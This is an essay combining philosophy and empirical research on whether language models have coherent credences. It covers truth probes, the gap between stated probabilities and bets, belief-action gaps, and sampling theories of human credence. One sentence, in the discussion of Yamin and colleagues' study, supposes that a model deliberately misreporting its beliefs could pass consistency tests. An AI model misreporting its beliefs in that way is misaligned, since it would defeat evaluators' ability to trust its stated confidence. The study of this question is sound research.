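An earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), tested two early kinds of probe. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was trained on statements labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues' probe was trained without labels to find a feature that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that both failed to generalise in very basic ways.

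Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the first kind of probe for LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model from Meta. After training on statements about animals, cities and other subjects, the probes classified scientific statements with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

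The probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training data. The network may still have had a representation of truth that a better probe could have found. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes the same ambiguity for groups of probes. If their readings can't be made coherent, the model may have no belief on the matter, or the probes may have missed it. Repeated failures by varied, well-trained probes would be much stronger evidence against an underlying credence than the failure of one probe.

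### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria are meant to rule out such lucky correlations. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations.

| Criterion | What it requires | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
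|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation generally separates true claims from false ones | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | It treats logically related claims consistently | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | Present when the probe's training data were diverse |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing output | Changing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed behaviour |

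The results were especially good for single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, language models can have beliefs. But the sampling defence requires an underlying state more coherent than the answers, and a moderate coherence result doesn't establish one. Some of the incoherence may also come from the probes.

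The uniformity result fits *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which examined definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. Some directions in the activations separated true statements from false ones in every domain, while others did so in only one. A probe trained on a single domain may pick up a mixture of both kinds of direction, which would explain why it fails in other domains.

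There is also evidence that models use the information probes detect. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that pushing activations along a direction associated with correctness changed error rates by 10.9 percentage points, while random directions had no effect. If such edits never changed a model's behaviour, the probe would have found information that the model contains but doesn't use, which would be a poor candidate for a credence.

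A feature that separates true from false is not a *degree* of belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) offers better evidence that networks represent graded probabilities. In its experiments, models received long sequences of symbols generated by random processes with hidden states. Anyone who knows such a process can calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far, and linear probes recovered these probabilities from the models' activations better than they recovered shuffled or random ones. However, the researchers fitted a new probe to each sequence and used only activations after the first 15,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show that a network has a single scale of credence for ordinary questions.

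### Coherent probabilities from incoherent answers?

The 2025 dice experiment by Zhu and colleagues bears most directly on whether models have coherent probabilities internally, even when their stated ones are incoherent. They tested Gemma-2-9b, whose stated probabilities for an event and its complement often did not add up to 1. They tried to recover more coherent probabilities from the model's embeddings, which here are the activations at the last token of the question, just before the network scores possible next tokens.

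They used 1,728 questions, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, each paired with its complement, the probability of rolling any other number. A second network, called an autoencoder, learned to compress each embedding into ten numbers and rebuild it from them. It also had to learn a sign change. If z is the first of the ten numbers, replacing z with −z and keeping the other nine should produce the embedding of the complementary question. Log-odds have this property, because the log-odds of not-A are minus the log-odds of A. The researchers therefore treated z as log-odds and converted it into a probability:

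P = e^z / (1 + e^z)

The autoencoder never received the true probabilities or Gemma's stated ones. The table gives the results for 480 new questions.

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of each pair's sum from 1 | Correlation with true probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's stated answers | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated answers, each divided by its pair's sum | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
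| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-change step | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on the true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that critical information might be lost when a model puts its judgment into text. But the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones and correlated with them at 0.90, so there is little sign that the answers were missing information about the dice.

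The coherence also came largely from the method. The sign-change step trains the autoencoder to satisfy the complement rule, and without it the recovered probabilities were less coherent than Gemma's stated answers. Dividing each stated answer by the sum of the two answers in its pair worked at least as well and didn't require looking inside the network. The linear probe fitted the training questions almost perfectly but failed on new ones.

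The complement rule is also a poor test of the sampling account, because a Bayesian sampler's judgments of A and not-A already add up to 1 on average. It would be more informative to train the autoencoder on complements and then check a law not used in training, such as the addition law. If the recovered probabilities of A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" satisfied that law more closely than the stated ones, that would be evidence of underlying coherence. If they were just as incoherent, that would count against it. Zhu and colleagues propose extending the method to conjunctions by imposing the relevant rule, which would make the method more useful, but the rule could then no longer serve as a test. They also propose editing the activations to see whether the answers become more coherent, which would show whether the model uses z.

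### Stated probabilities and bets

A model's choices provide evidence about its credences without requiring access to the network, but they also depend on its preferences. Suppose a bet wins 2 units if an event happens and loses 1 unit if it doesn't. If p is the model's credence that the event will happen, the bet's expected value is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/3. A model that states a probability of 60% but refuses the bet may have a much lower credence than it stated, or it may avoid risk.

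In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence, then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives 80% should bet against it, because by the model's own estimate the market price is too high. The models bet on the side their own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin toss. Pal and colleagues conclude that models often act inconsistently with their beliefs.

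The market's probability might have changed the models' credences, but this doesn't easily explain bets on the wrong side. Someone who moves from 70% partway toward the market's 80% should still bet against the event. Avoiding risk would make bets smaller without changing their direction. A preference for backing the more likely outcome could explain the wrong-side bets, since a model with that preference would bet on an event it considers 70% likely even at a price of 80%. Pal and colleagues told the models what to maximise, but *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models tend to fall back on their own preferences when a user specifies different ones.

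Sampling could also produce many mismatches between a model's statements and its bets. Suppose the underlying probability is 0.70, the market's is 0.60, and the model draws five fresh samples with β = 1 for its statement and another five for its bet. Each judgment is above 0.60 only if at least four of its five samples are successes, which happens 53% of the time. The statement and the bet would fall on the same side of the market's probability only about half the time, even though both come from the same credence.

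If sampling noise alone explained why the models' bets disagreed with their stated confidence, two bets on the same question would disagree just as often, but the bets were much more stable than that. When Pal and colleagues gave two different instructions about what to maximise, the directions of each model's bets under the two instructions correlated at about 0.85 to 0.90. Something systematic must therefore have separated the bets from the stated confidence. Unless it was a preference, it is evidence against these models having a single credence behind both their bets and their stated confidence.

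Pal and colleagues also tested how models update on new evidence. They gave each model part of a patient's record, measured the probability it assigned to diabetes, then revealed the rest and measured it again. They used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been, given the first and the model's own estimates of how likely the new evidence was with and without diabetes. The typical gap between the calculated and measured probabilities ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For most models, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* similarly found that models answering without reasoning updated inaccurately even when a simple formula gave the correct result.

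Large gaps of this kind don't rule out coherent underlying probabilities, because a pull toward 0.5 greatly distorts the ratio between small likelihoods. Suppose the new evidence has a probability of 0.04 if the patient has diabetes and 0.01 otherwise, so it should quadruple the odds of diabetes. With d = 0.1, the average judgments are 0.132 and 0.108, which would raise the odds by only about a fifth. The gaps would count against the sampling account only if researchers showed that no single d could explain a model's errors across many such cases.

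The results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. In another test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, but 0.04 when they used token probabilities. A mismatch between confidence and behaviour may therefore come from a faulty measure of confidence.

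### One credence behind many choices

Yamin and colleagues' *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests stated probabilities without assuming any particular preferences. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout gave probabilities for medical conditions and, in separate conversations, decided whether to diagnose each condition, rule it out or defer.

If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient, the model's decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only the first group. If a larger share of the first group turns out to be ill, the decisions reflected information that the stated 30% left out. The study found that decisions added information in all 16 combinations of model setting and medical task. Adding the decision to the stated probability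 reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama.

A second test checked whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, and only one, Llama on childhood fever, clearly failed. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are imperfect but useful summaries of what drives a model's decisions, and that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. They add that passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model has the credence it states, since a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

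Failing the first test doesn't rule out a single credence either. If a stated probability comes from a few samples, it is a noisy estimate of p. A decision based on fresh samples then adds information about p, and therefore about the patient. This alone would make a sampling model with one coherent p fail the test.

Smolin and Wilder allow for such noise by treating the credence as a hidden number, z, that affects every answer imperfectly. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the questions asked how probable something was and 13 asked for a decision. The relation between z and a yes-or-no decision was

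log-odds of choosing "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

where a and b depend on the question and b is positive, so a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, z explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers it predicted. It did much worse for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't detectably improve the predictions.

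Twelve of the decisions presented four problems in three ways, as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models often required a higher credence for a bet than for an equivalent threshold, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models, but they do not claim that this settles the philosophical question.

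This is the best behavioural evidence that one state underlies many answers. The models were mostly newer than those Pal and colleagues tested, and the tasks didn't require them to compare their own probability with a market's. The results would have counted against an underlying credence if z had failed to predict decisions from stated probabilities, or if each way of presenting a problem had needed its own z.

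But the study concerns one proposition at a time. A model could have a stable z for "A" and a higher, equally stable z for "A and B". The findings therefore support underlying credences but don't show that they cohere with one another. Yamin and colleagues' study suggests that these are separate matters, since models that did well on its tests of decisions did not necessarily satisfy the law of total probability.

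A model's underlying credence may also be partly specific to a single run. When Smolin and Wilder had models reason before answering, stated probabilities usually predicted decisions better if both followed the same piece of reasoning. Probabilities stated after a different piece of reasoning about the same case still helped predict decisions, which suggests that some of the credence existed before the reasoning and some formed during it.

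Declining to answer is another kind of choice. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence and a measure based on token probabilities each helped predict when four models would abstain, even after controlling for the other. This would happen if both were noisy measures of one credence, but also if the models had two separate signals. The token-based measure accounted for only 15% of the variation in GPT-4o's abstentions, so preferences and other influences could explain much of the rest.

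### Information that does not control the choice

Researchers can combine probes with a model's choices to check whether it acts on the information in its activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a small maze drawn in text, where the model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated the probabilities encoded in the model's activations for its position, for having the key and for the door being open. The researchers inferred the model's preferences from its moves, then calculated how much expected value each move lost compared with the best move under the estimated probabilities.

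They called this loss the belief-action gap. It averaged 0.467 when they forced the model to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Yet the probes recovered the model's position less precisely after reasoning. On maze states held out of the probes' training, they found the exact cell 13% of the time, down from 35%. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs sharper.

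The size of the gap is less certain than it appears because it depends on the inferred preferences. Before reasoning, these preferences predicted only 29% of the moves in new cases, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. After reasoning, they predicted 45%. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from poor estimates of the model's preferences.

Edits to the reasoning and the activations provide more direct evidence. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's move tended to follow the transplanted text. Probes could read information about the maze from the activations, but editing the activations gave only limited control over the move. In three examples, the model chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately.

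## Philosophical argument: what a credence is if judgments are sampled

Suppose a woman judges the chance of rain tomorrow by imagining five tomorrows. It rains in three of them, and after the Bayesian sampler's correction (with β = 1) she says 57%. An hour later a friend asks her the same question. She imagines five more tomorrows, it rains in four, and she says 71%. If she kept imagining tomorrows forever, it would rain in 65% of them. It is not obvious which of these numbers, if any, is her credence.

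Philosophers had several accounts of credence before anyone proposed mental sampling, and incoherent or wavering judgments cause different problems for each.

### Accounts that start from behaviour

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti both tied credence to betting. As Jackson explains, de Finetti held that a person's credences are just their betting behaviour, whereas Ramsey used bets to measure something else. Ramsey described a degree of belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it", a description he admitted was vague.

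De Finetti's account can accommodate incoherence, because the ferry passenger who prices A at 0.21 and "A and B" at 0.29 has those credences. Sampling is more of a problem for the account. If the woman prices a ticket on rain by imagining a few ways tomorrow could go, her credence rises from 0.57 to 0.71 within an hour, although she has learned nothing about the weather. Ramsey can reply that a poor measurement doesn't change what it measures. But then he has to say what the bets were measuring, and it can't be her readiness to act if that varies as much as her prices. Her average price isn't quite right either, because the correction would make it settle at 0.61 instead of 0.65.

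Leonard Savage derived credences from preferences. Suppose someone doesn't care whether a prize depends on rain tomorrow or on drawing one of seven winning balls from a bag of ten. Their credence in rain is then 0.7. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, there is a set of probabilities and a scale of values on which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. Philosophers call such a result a representation theorem. One condition is that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

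The theorem applies only to people who meet the conditions. If someone would rather stake a prize on "A and B" than on A, no set of probabilities matches their preferences. Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* (2016), calls the conjunction fallacy "particularly bad news" for anyone who defines credences this way. Taken strictly, the definition implies that such a person has no credences, rather than irrational ones.

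Consistent preferences can also mislead. Jackson borrows an example about people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. She thinks epistemologists have become less eager to define credences by bets or preferences, though she cites Elliott (2021) as an exception.

David Lewis and Donald Davidson took the view of an outside observer who looks at everything a person does and ascribes the probabilities and desires that make the best sense of it, assuming that the person is trying to maximise expected value. Occasional lapses don't matter, because the best overall interpretation can leave some behaviour unexplained. But if someone regularly bets on "A and B" over A, the observer has to treat a whole pattern of behaviour as error or ascribe incoherent credences. An observer who had read the sampling theories could instead ascribe coherent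 probabilities and suppose that the person judges by drawing a few samples from them. This might fit the person's behaviour better, but it weakens the assumption that the person maximises expected value.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, who came up with the example of the Zen monk who has credences but no interest in betting, proposed leaving credence undefined. They treat it as a basic notion, justified because it helps explain what people do, infer and feel. Incoherent credences aren't a problem for this view, since it doesn't tie credences to rational preferences. But it also doesn't explain what would make the woman's credence in rain 0.65 and not 0.57. Icard objects that even if credence is a basic notion, we still need to know what the numbers mean. Jackson reports that Hájek has since given up the view.

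### Credence as a sampling propensity

Icard answers that the numbers are chances, and that a person's subjective probability for an event is the propensity of their internal model to produce it. On this view, the woman's subjective probability for rain was 0.65 throughout the hour.

He illustrates this with a Galton box, an upright board studded with pins. Pebbles dropped in at the top bounce from pin to pin and pile up mostly in the middle slots at the bottom. The arrangement of the pins determines the chance that the next pebble lands in a given slot, but the box contains no record of that chance.

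Icard sets three conditions that anything we call subjective probability should meet, without trying to define the term. It should capture how plausible things look from the person's own point of view, respond to evidence, and combine with the person's desires to guide action. He argues that sampling propensities meet all three conditions, at least for many everyday judgments. He doesn't claim that they are the only kind of subjective probability. A government deciding how much to invest in alternative energy, for example, may calculate its probabilities explicitly.

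His main example is about furniture. A room may or may not contain a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, which makes 32 possible rooms. One can ask 80 different questions about how likely one item is given which of the other four are present. With 40 items, the number of possible rooms would exceed a trillion. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that people cannot keep explicit probabilities ready for every combination of evidence, because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

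Icard's model needs only ten numbers. It is a network of five nodes, one per item, each of which is on or off. Every pair of nodes has a weight, which is positive if the items tend to occur together, like a stove and a sink, and negative if they don't, like a stove and a chair. The network repeatedly picks a node at random and turns it on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the sum of its weights with the nodes that are currently on. After enough steps, the nodes that are on describe one imagined room, which is a sample.

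To ask about rooms with a window and a lamp, we hold those two nodes on and let the others vary. The chair's weights with them are 0.9 and 1.1, so if the stove and the sink are off, x is 2 and the chair comes on with probability 0.88. If the stove is on, its weight of −1.1 lowers x to 0.9 and the probability to 0.71. Over many runs, 81% of rooms with a window and a lamp contain a chair. If we hold the stove and the sink on instead, 24% do. The network stores neither percentage, but in each case it has a definite propensity to turn the chair on.

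Icard also needs a rule that turns samples into answers. The simplest rule is to take the majority answer from a few samples, as in the button task, and break ties at random. In his network, 56% of rooms with a sink also have a stove. Someone who draws three samples will therefore say that a room with a sink has a stove 59% of the time and deny it otherwise, even though their knowledge of rooms stays the same.

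When more is at stake, the person adds up how well each action would turn out across the samples and picks the one with the highest total. Suppose someone deciding whether to walk home or take the bus imagines three journeys, two dry and one wet. If walking is worth 2 in the dry and −6 in the rain, and the bus is worth 0 either way, walking scores 2 + 2 − 6 = −2 and the bus scores 0. The person takes the bus even though most of the imagined journeys were dry. Sampling propensities would guide action through a rule like this.

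### A coherent mechanism with incoherent answers

A sampling propensity can't break the laws of probability. For example, a stove and a sink can't be more probable than a stove, because every run that produces both also produces a stove. Icard concludes that a coherent mechanism can still produce incoherent behaviour. Samples vary from one occasion to the next, and people may build different models for two versions of the same question or use a good model badly.

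For example, Icard suggests that the people who expected more words ending in "-ing" than words with "n" in the sixth place may have searched for each kind separately, without noticing that one kind includes the other. Comparing separate searches is a sensible way to decide whether sunshine tomorrow is more likely than a frog leaping a metre high, but it fails when one event is a special case of the other. He would say that these people misused their mental tools, not that their degrees of belief were incoherent.

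The demand that credences be coherent makes sense only if they could be incoherent. Icard's subjective probabilities are automatically coherent, so he shifts the question of rational credence to how people use them: which model to consult, how many samples to draw, and how much bias to tolerate for speed. Someone who thinks the ferry passenger has incoherent credences will feel that Icard has changed the subject. Icard replies that philosophers introduce credence with ordinary examples, such as being surer of the sunset than of sausages for dinner, and that sampling propensities may underlie such judgments.

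The guarantee of coherence also applies only within a single model. If two ways of putting a question lead someone to build two models, the probabilities in one need not agree with those in the other. Icard accepts this, and says that subjective probabilities, as he defines them, vary over time and between contexts.

One might object that the woman can't have a credence of 0.65 if she has no access to that number. Icard answers that the older accounts have the same problem. People can't read their credences off their own preferences either, and an outside observer may ascribe a figure they would reject.

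### Judgments that don't come from samples

Icard admits that some credences have nothing to do with sampling. For example, he thinks it very likely that P and NP are different, which means, roughly, that a computer can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He bases this on expert opinion and the mathematical evidence, not on imagining many mathematical worlds and finding that P and NP differ in most of them.

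People also seem not to sample when they answer some very easy questions. If a die has five red faces and one green, practically everyone who gets a single guess at the next roll says red. A person who drew one sample would say green one time in six, and a person who drew three and went with the majority would say it about 7% of the time. Icard expects sampling when a problem is hard, but not too hard, and the person has a rich intuitive model of the subject, though he concedes that this is too vague.

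A more troubling case is a hiker who meets a snake. Harmless snakes are far more common on this trail, but the hiker thinks at once of a bite. Falk Lieder and colleagues proposed that people sample extreme outcomes much more often than those outcomes occur, because otherwise people would hardly ever think of them. They estimate that if a driver deciding whether to text at the wheel imagined outcomes at their true rates, the driver would need 700 million samples for an even chance of thinking of a disaster.

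If the hiker's samples overstate the danger, the hiker's credence in a bite could be either the high rate of sampling or the low figure they would give on reflection. Icard leans toward the sampling rate because it drives the fright. But this fits badly with his own rule for decisions. If the hiker imagines bites more often because bites are terrible, and then adds up how terrible each imagined outcome is, they count the harm twice. The mind could correct for the oversampling, but then the corrected figure seems the better candidate.

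Not everything that comes to mind is a sample. Someone can keep picturing a snake reciting Shakespeare's sonnets without thinking that this might happen. Icard has no general test for telling idle images from samples.

### Norby's case against stored credences

In Icard's account, random answers come from a definite probability. Norby, in *Uncertainty without all the doubt* (2015), starts from much the same psychology but concludes that people mostly don't have credences of the kind philosophers talk about.

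Norby argues against the storage hypothesis, the view that credences are stable states that exist before a question comes up and predict a person's judgments and choices. He compares such a credence to a map in one's pocket, ready to consult. The hypothesis doesn't require the brain to contain a written list of probabilities, and Norby aims to reject even the weaker claim that people behave *as if* they had stable credences.

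He describes a man named Lot who has bought a lottery ticket. If someone mentions the lottery, Lot says it is very likely, but not certain, that he won't be able to afford a new car this year. When Lot wonders whether he will be driving a sports car to work next year, he doesn't think of the ticket and takes it as settled that he won't. Between the two judgments, he has not reasoned about the lottery or received any news of it.

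Norby explains this by how memory works. A person facing a question retrieves a small, partly random set of possibilities and divides their confidence among only those. If Lot retrieves both "I can't afford a car" and "I win and can afford one", he gives nearly all his confidence to the first and a little to the second. If he retrieves only the first, he gives it all his confidence. Between the two occasions, his memory held each possibility with no credence attached.

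Lot's case alone is weak evidence. If his chance of winning is one in a million, his confidence that he can't afford a car moves only between 0.999999 and 1, and he might have ignored the ticket because it was irrelevant. Norby accepts that only experiments can settle whether people really lose sight of a possibility or just set it aside, and he describes early results from a study he ran with Phillips. Participants learned that 90% of cartoon robots with a certain feature belonged to one category. They then saw ten such robots in a row and could win money by correctly saying whether all ten belonged to the category. The chance that all ten did was 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, yet a clear majority said they did.

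Control conditions suggested that the participants had learned the 90% figure and weren't just bad at multiplying. When they had to think about all ten robots at once, they were more likely to say that at least one was from the other category. A defender of stored credences could argue from this that the participants evidently did retain something like a credence of 0.9. Norby would reply that this credence didn't guide their answers, so it can't be used to predict them.

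He puts more weight on cases where no small possibility is overlooked. He cites unpacking effects, which sampling theorists explain by where a search starts, and an experiment by Redden and Frederick. They offered people a gamble paying $50 if a die came up even, or one paying $50 if it came up 1, 4 or 6. People preferred the first gamble and rated it as more likely to win. Most gave both a probability of 50%, but even they tended to rate the even numbers as likelier. They may have calculated the probability and rated the gambles by intuition, but then it is hard to say which was their credence.

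Norby also cites work by Stewart and colleagues, in which an 80% chance of a prize looked much better than a 70% chance to people who had recently seen many probabilities between the two, and only slightly better to people who hadn't. This is less damaging to the view that credences are stored, because it concerns how much weight people give to probabilities they have read, which can change while their beliefs stay the same.

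### What persists instead

Norby proposes "proto-credences" in place of stored credences. Before anyone can make a decision, something has to settle which possibilities they will consider. Much of this must happen automatically, because a deliberate choice would need its own preparation, and so on without end. Norby likens the automatic process to a filter. A person's proto-credences represent everything they think might be the case, and the filter lets a few of those possibilities through. The person treats these as the only possibilities and assigns a likelihood to each.

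A possibility's chance of getting through the filter depends on the situation. Lot is more likely to think of winning while he is holding the ticket. But this is the chance that he *considers* winning, not how likely he thinks it is. Norby suggests that if we want a degree of proto-credence at all, we should identify it with the whole set of likelihoods that Lot might assign on different occasions. Norby sees no good reason to treat the figure Lot would give when he is most careful as his true credence.

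Norby considers two attempts to defend the view that people store credences. Some philosophers hold that people have several conflicting sets of credences and use different sets in different situations. Norby objects that one could describe any behaviour, however erratic, in this way, so the description explains nothing. Others say that Lot has an outright belief that he will lose, and that his credence surfaces only when the lottery becomes relevant. Norby replies that this is a name for Lot's habit of ignoring the ticket, not an explanation of it, and that it does not account for the unpacking effects.

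He leaves open how far the instability extends. People's judgments might be steady under some conditions, for instance when they think in frequencies.

### Holton's doubt

Norby thinks people form credences on the spot, but Richard Holton denies that they form them at all. He argues that keeping track of a probability for every proposition, and of how each depends on the others, would overwhelm creatures with limited memories, so people simplify by treating most matters as settled. In one line of research he cites, some people learned that an animal in a story was *probably* a dog, and others learned that it was a dog. Both groups thought it equally likely to chew slippers, even though the first group remembered the "probably".

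Holton says that when people can't ignore their own ignorance, they treat both a proposition and its denial as "live" possibilities, which he calls partial belief. For example, a man who has heard rumours about a friend may stop telling that friend secrets because he now treats both loyalty and disloyalty as live possibilities. The man need not assign a probability to either, or even think one more probable than the other.

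When people say there is a 70% chance of rain, Holton takes them to be expressing an ordinary belief about a chance. The number is part of what they believe and doesn't measure how strongly they believe it. Jackson describes a related family of theories on which a credence of 0.5 in heads just is the belief that heads has a probability of 0.5. Such theories have difficulty with small children, who seem to be more or less confident of things without having the concept of probability. Holton can say that children have partial beliefs.

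Holton also draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's work with doctors. Suppose 1% of people have an illness, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. Someone who tests positive then has about a 9% chance of being ill. Fewer than one in ten experienced doctors solved a problem of this kind when it was given in percentages. About half solved it when it was given in numbers of people, such as 10 ill people in 1,000, of whom 9 test positive, and 89 positive results among the other 990. Holton argues that if people reasoned with degrees of belief, the percentages should have helped, because they are the degrees that Bayes' rule requires. The doctors instead did better when the arithmetic was easier, which suggests that they were calculating the answer.

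This is a good argument about deliberate reasoning with probabilities. It is much weaker against sampling accounts, because Holton limits his claim to explicit beliefs and allows that unconscious systems may use probabilistic information, though he doubts that "credence" is a good description of what they contain. Partial belief also seems too coarse to explain some of the evidence. In probability-matching experiments, people who faced two live possibilities pressed the better button about as often as it was correct, so something in them was tracking how probable each outcome was.

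### Where Icard and Norby disagree

Icard and Norby reach different conclusions but agree on a good deal. Both hold that people answer questions by bringing a few possibilities to mind, partly at random, and that something more lasting determines which ones are likely to come up. Both expect the same person to give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Icard describes their views as complementary. He thinks that Norby comes close to the sampling view when discussing proto-credences, but that Norby doesn't count them as real subjective probabilities.

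Icard and Norby could agree on every answer the woman will ever give and still disagree about whether the disposition behind her answers should be called a "credence". Icard would say that she had a credence of 0.65 in rain all along and reported it imperfectly twice. Norby would say that she had a credence of 0.57, then one of 0.71, and that only a tendency to call certain possibilities to mind lasted.

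Part of the disagreement is real, though, because the two theories describe different tendencies. In Icard's theory, the rate at which an outcome comes to mind *is* its probability. In Norby's, the person retrieves a possibility and then assigns it a likelihood, which can be very different from the rate at which it comes to mind. Lot might think of winning on one occasion in ten and still regard it as a one-in-a-million chance, and it would be absurd to say that his credence in winning was 0.1.

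Icard could reply that whether the lottery occurs to Lot affects which model Lot builds, and that his credence is the propensity of the model once built. A model that includes the ticket produces a win once in a million runs, and one that leaves it out never does. This reply avoids the absurd result, but it makes Lot's credence depend on the situation, which is most of what Norby wanted. Icard can still hold that *within* a situation a single coherent probability can underlie many different answers.

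The sampling defence of human judgment depends on that remaining claim. If Icard is right to call the propensity a credence, people can have coherent credences even when they give incoherent answers. On Norby's usage, the ferry passenger's credences are 0.21 and 0.29 when she forms them. Sampling would then explain how she came to have these credences, and perhaps excuse her, but they would still be incoherent.

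Experiments on people give some support to both sides. A few fixed probabilities, distorted by one rule, predicted students' average answers to 20 questions about ice and frost fairly well, which is evidence against Norby's claim that stable credences can't predict judgments. Unpacking effects support Norby, since people give the same event different probabilities depending on which examples a question mentions. "Credence" therefore seems a fair name for the disposition when one number predicts a person's answers to many questions, but not when each rewording requires a new number.

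### Replies and later work

The Brains Blog hosted a symposium on Norby's paper, with commentaries by Keith Frankish, Jennifer Nagel and Nicholas J.J. Smith and replies from Norby. In the discussion, Frankish wrote that he and Norby agreed on "some kind of stable implicit credence", on the instability of explicit credences, and on the importance of the processes that connect the two. If Frankish is right, Norby has rejected less than his attack on the storage hypothesis suggests.

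Frankish added that explicit attitudes in general may be unstable. When people say what they believe or want, they are often deciding what to commit themselves to for the moment, and the options they happen to think of influence the decision. He thought this strengthened Norby's case. It also means that instability is a reason to doubt credences only if it is a reason to doubt beliefs and desires as well.

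He also questioned whether Norby's argument applies to the Lewis and Davidson account, because on that account an observer already looks for the *stable* attitudes that best explain what a person does. Lot is easy to interpret this way, since the observer can ascribe to him a steady, very low credence in winning and treat the occasions when he forgets the ticket as lapses. People who are swayed by every change of wording are harder to interpret, because any steady credence the observer picks will conflict with many of their answers.

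Another commenter raised the finding that evidence against a belief sometimes makes people more confident of it. Norby's theory seems to predict the opposite, since the evidence should bring the contrary possibility to mind. Norby replied, using Holton's term, that people with entrenched views may process the evidence so shallowly that the contrary possibility never becomes "live", and that surviving the challenge then makes them more confident. He called this a first attempt. The reply makes the theory harder to test, because a possibility that comes to mind may or may not count as live.

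Clarke (2022), in *Credences are degrees of belief*, thinks philosophers are wrong to treat credence and felt confidence as the same thing, although the two often rise and fall together. On his view, credence is a technical concept that theorists introduced to generalise belief, so belief is a special case of credence, as a circle is a special case of an ellipse. If he is right, experiments in which people's confidence shifts with the wording don't automatically show that their credences shift.

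Jackson, by contrast, treats credence as similar to ordinary confidence, so on her view an incoherent answer may simply express an incoherent credence. She also points out that philosophers have hardly applied several of their theories of belief to credence. One is functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its role, including its causes and effects. D'Ambrosio and Jackson defended a functionalist view of credence in 2024.

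For a functionalist, whether a sampling propensity is a credence depends on how fully it plays the role of a credence, which may vary from case to case. The woman's propensity to imagine rain affects both what she says about tomorrow and whether she takes an umbrella. The hiker's propensity to imagine a bite makes them jump back from the snake, but has little effect on what they say about the danger once they are safely past it.

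## Does the sampling defence carry over to language models?

According to the sampling defence, incoherent answers do not rule out credences in a language model if the answers are noisy readings of a coherent state that responds to evidence and guides what the model does.

The sampling defence removes an objection to model credences, but showing that models have credences requires separate evidence. If bathroom scales show 70 kilograms and then 72, the variation doesn't show whether they are weighing someone or are faulty with nobody on them.

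The sampling defence may not remove the objection completely. Suppose that systems with credences break the conjunction rule in 20% of tests and systems without them do so in 50%. A violation would still be evidence that a model has no credences, since it would be 2.5 times as likely from a system without them. The defence cancels the objection only if systems with credences would make the same errors about as often as systems without them.

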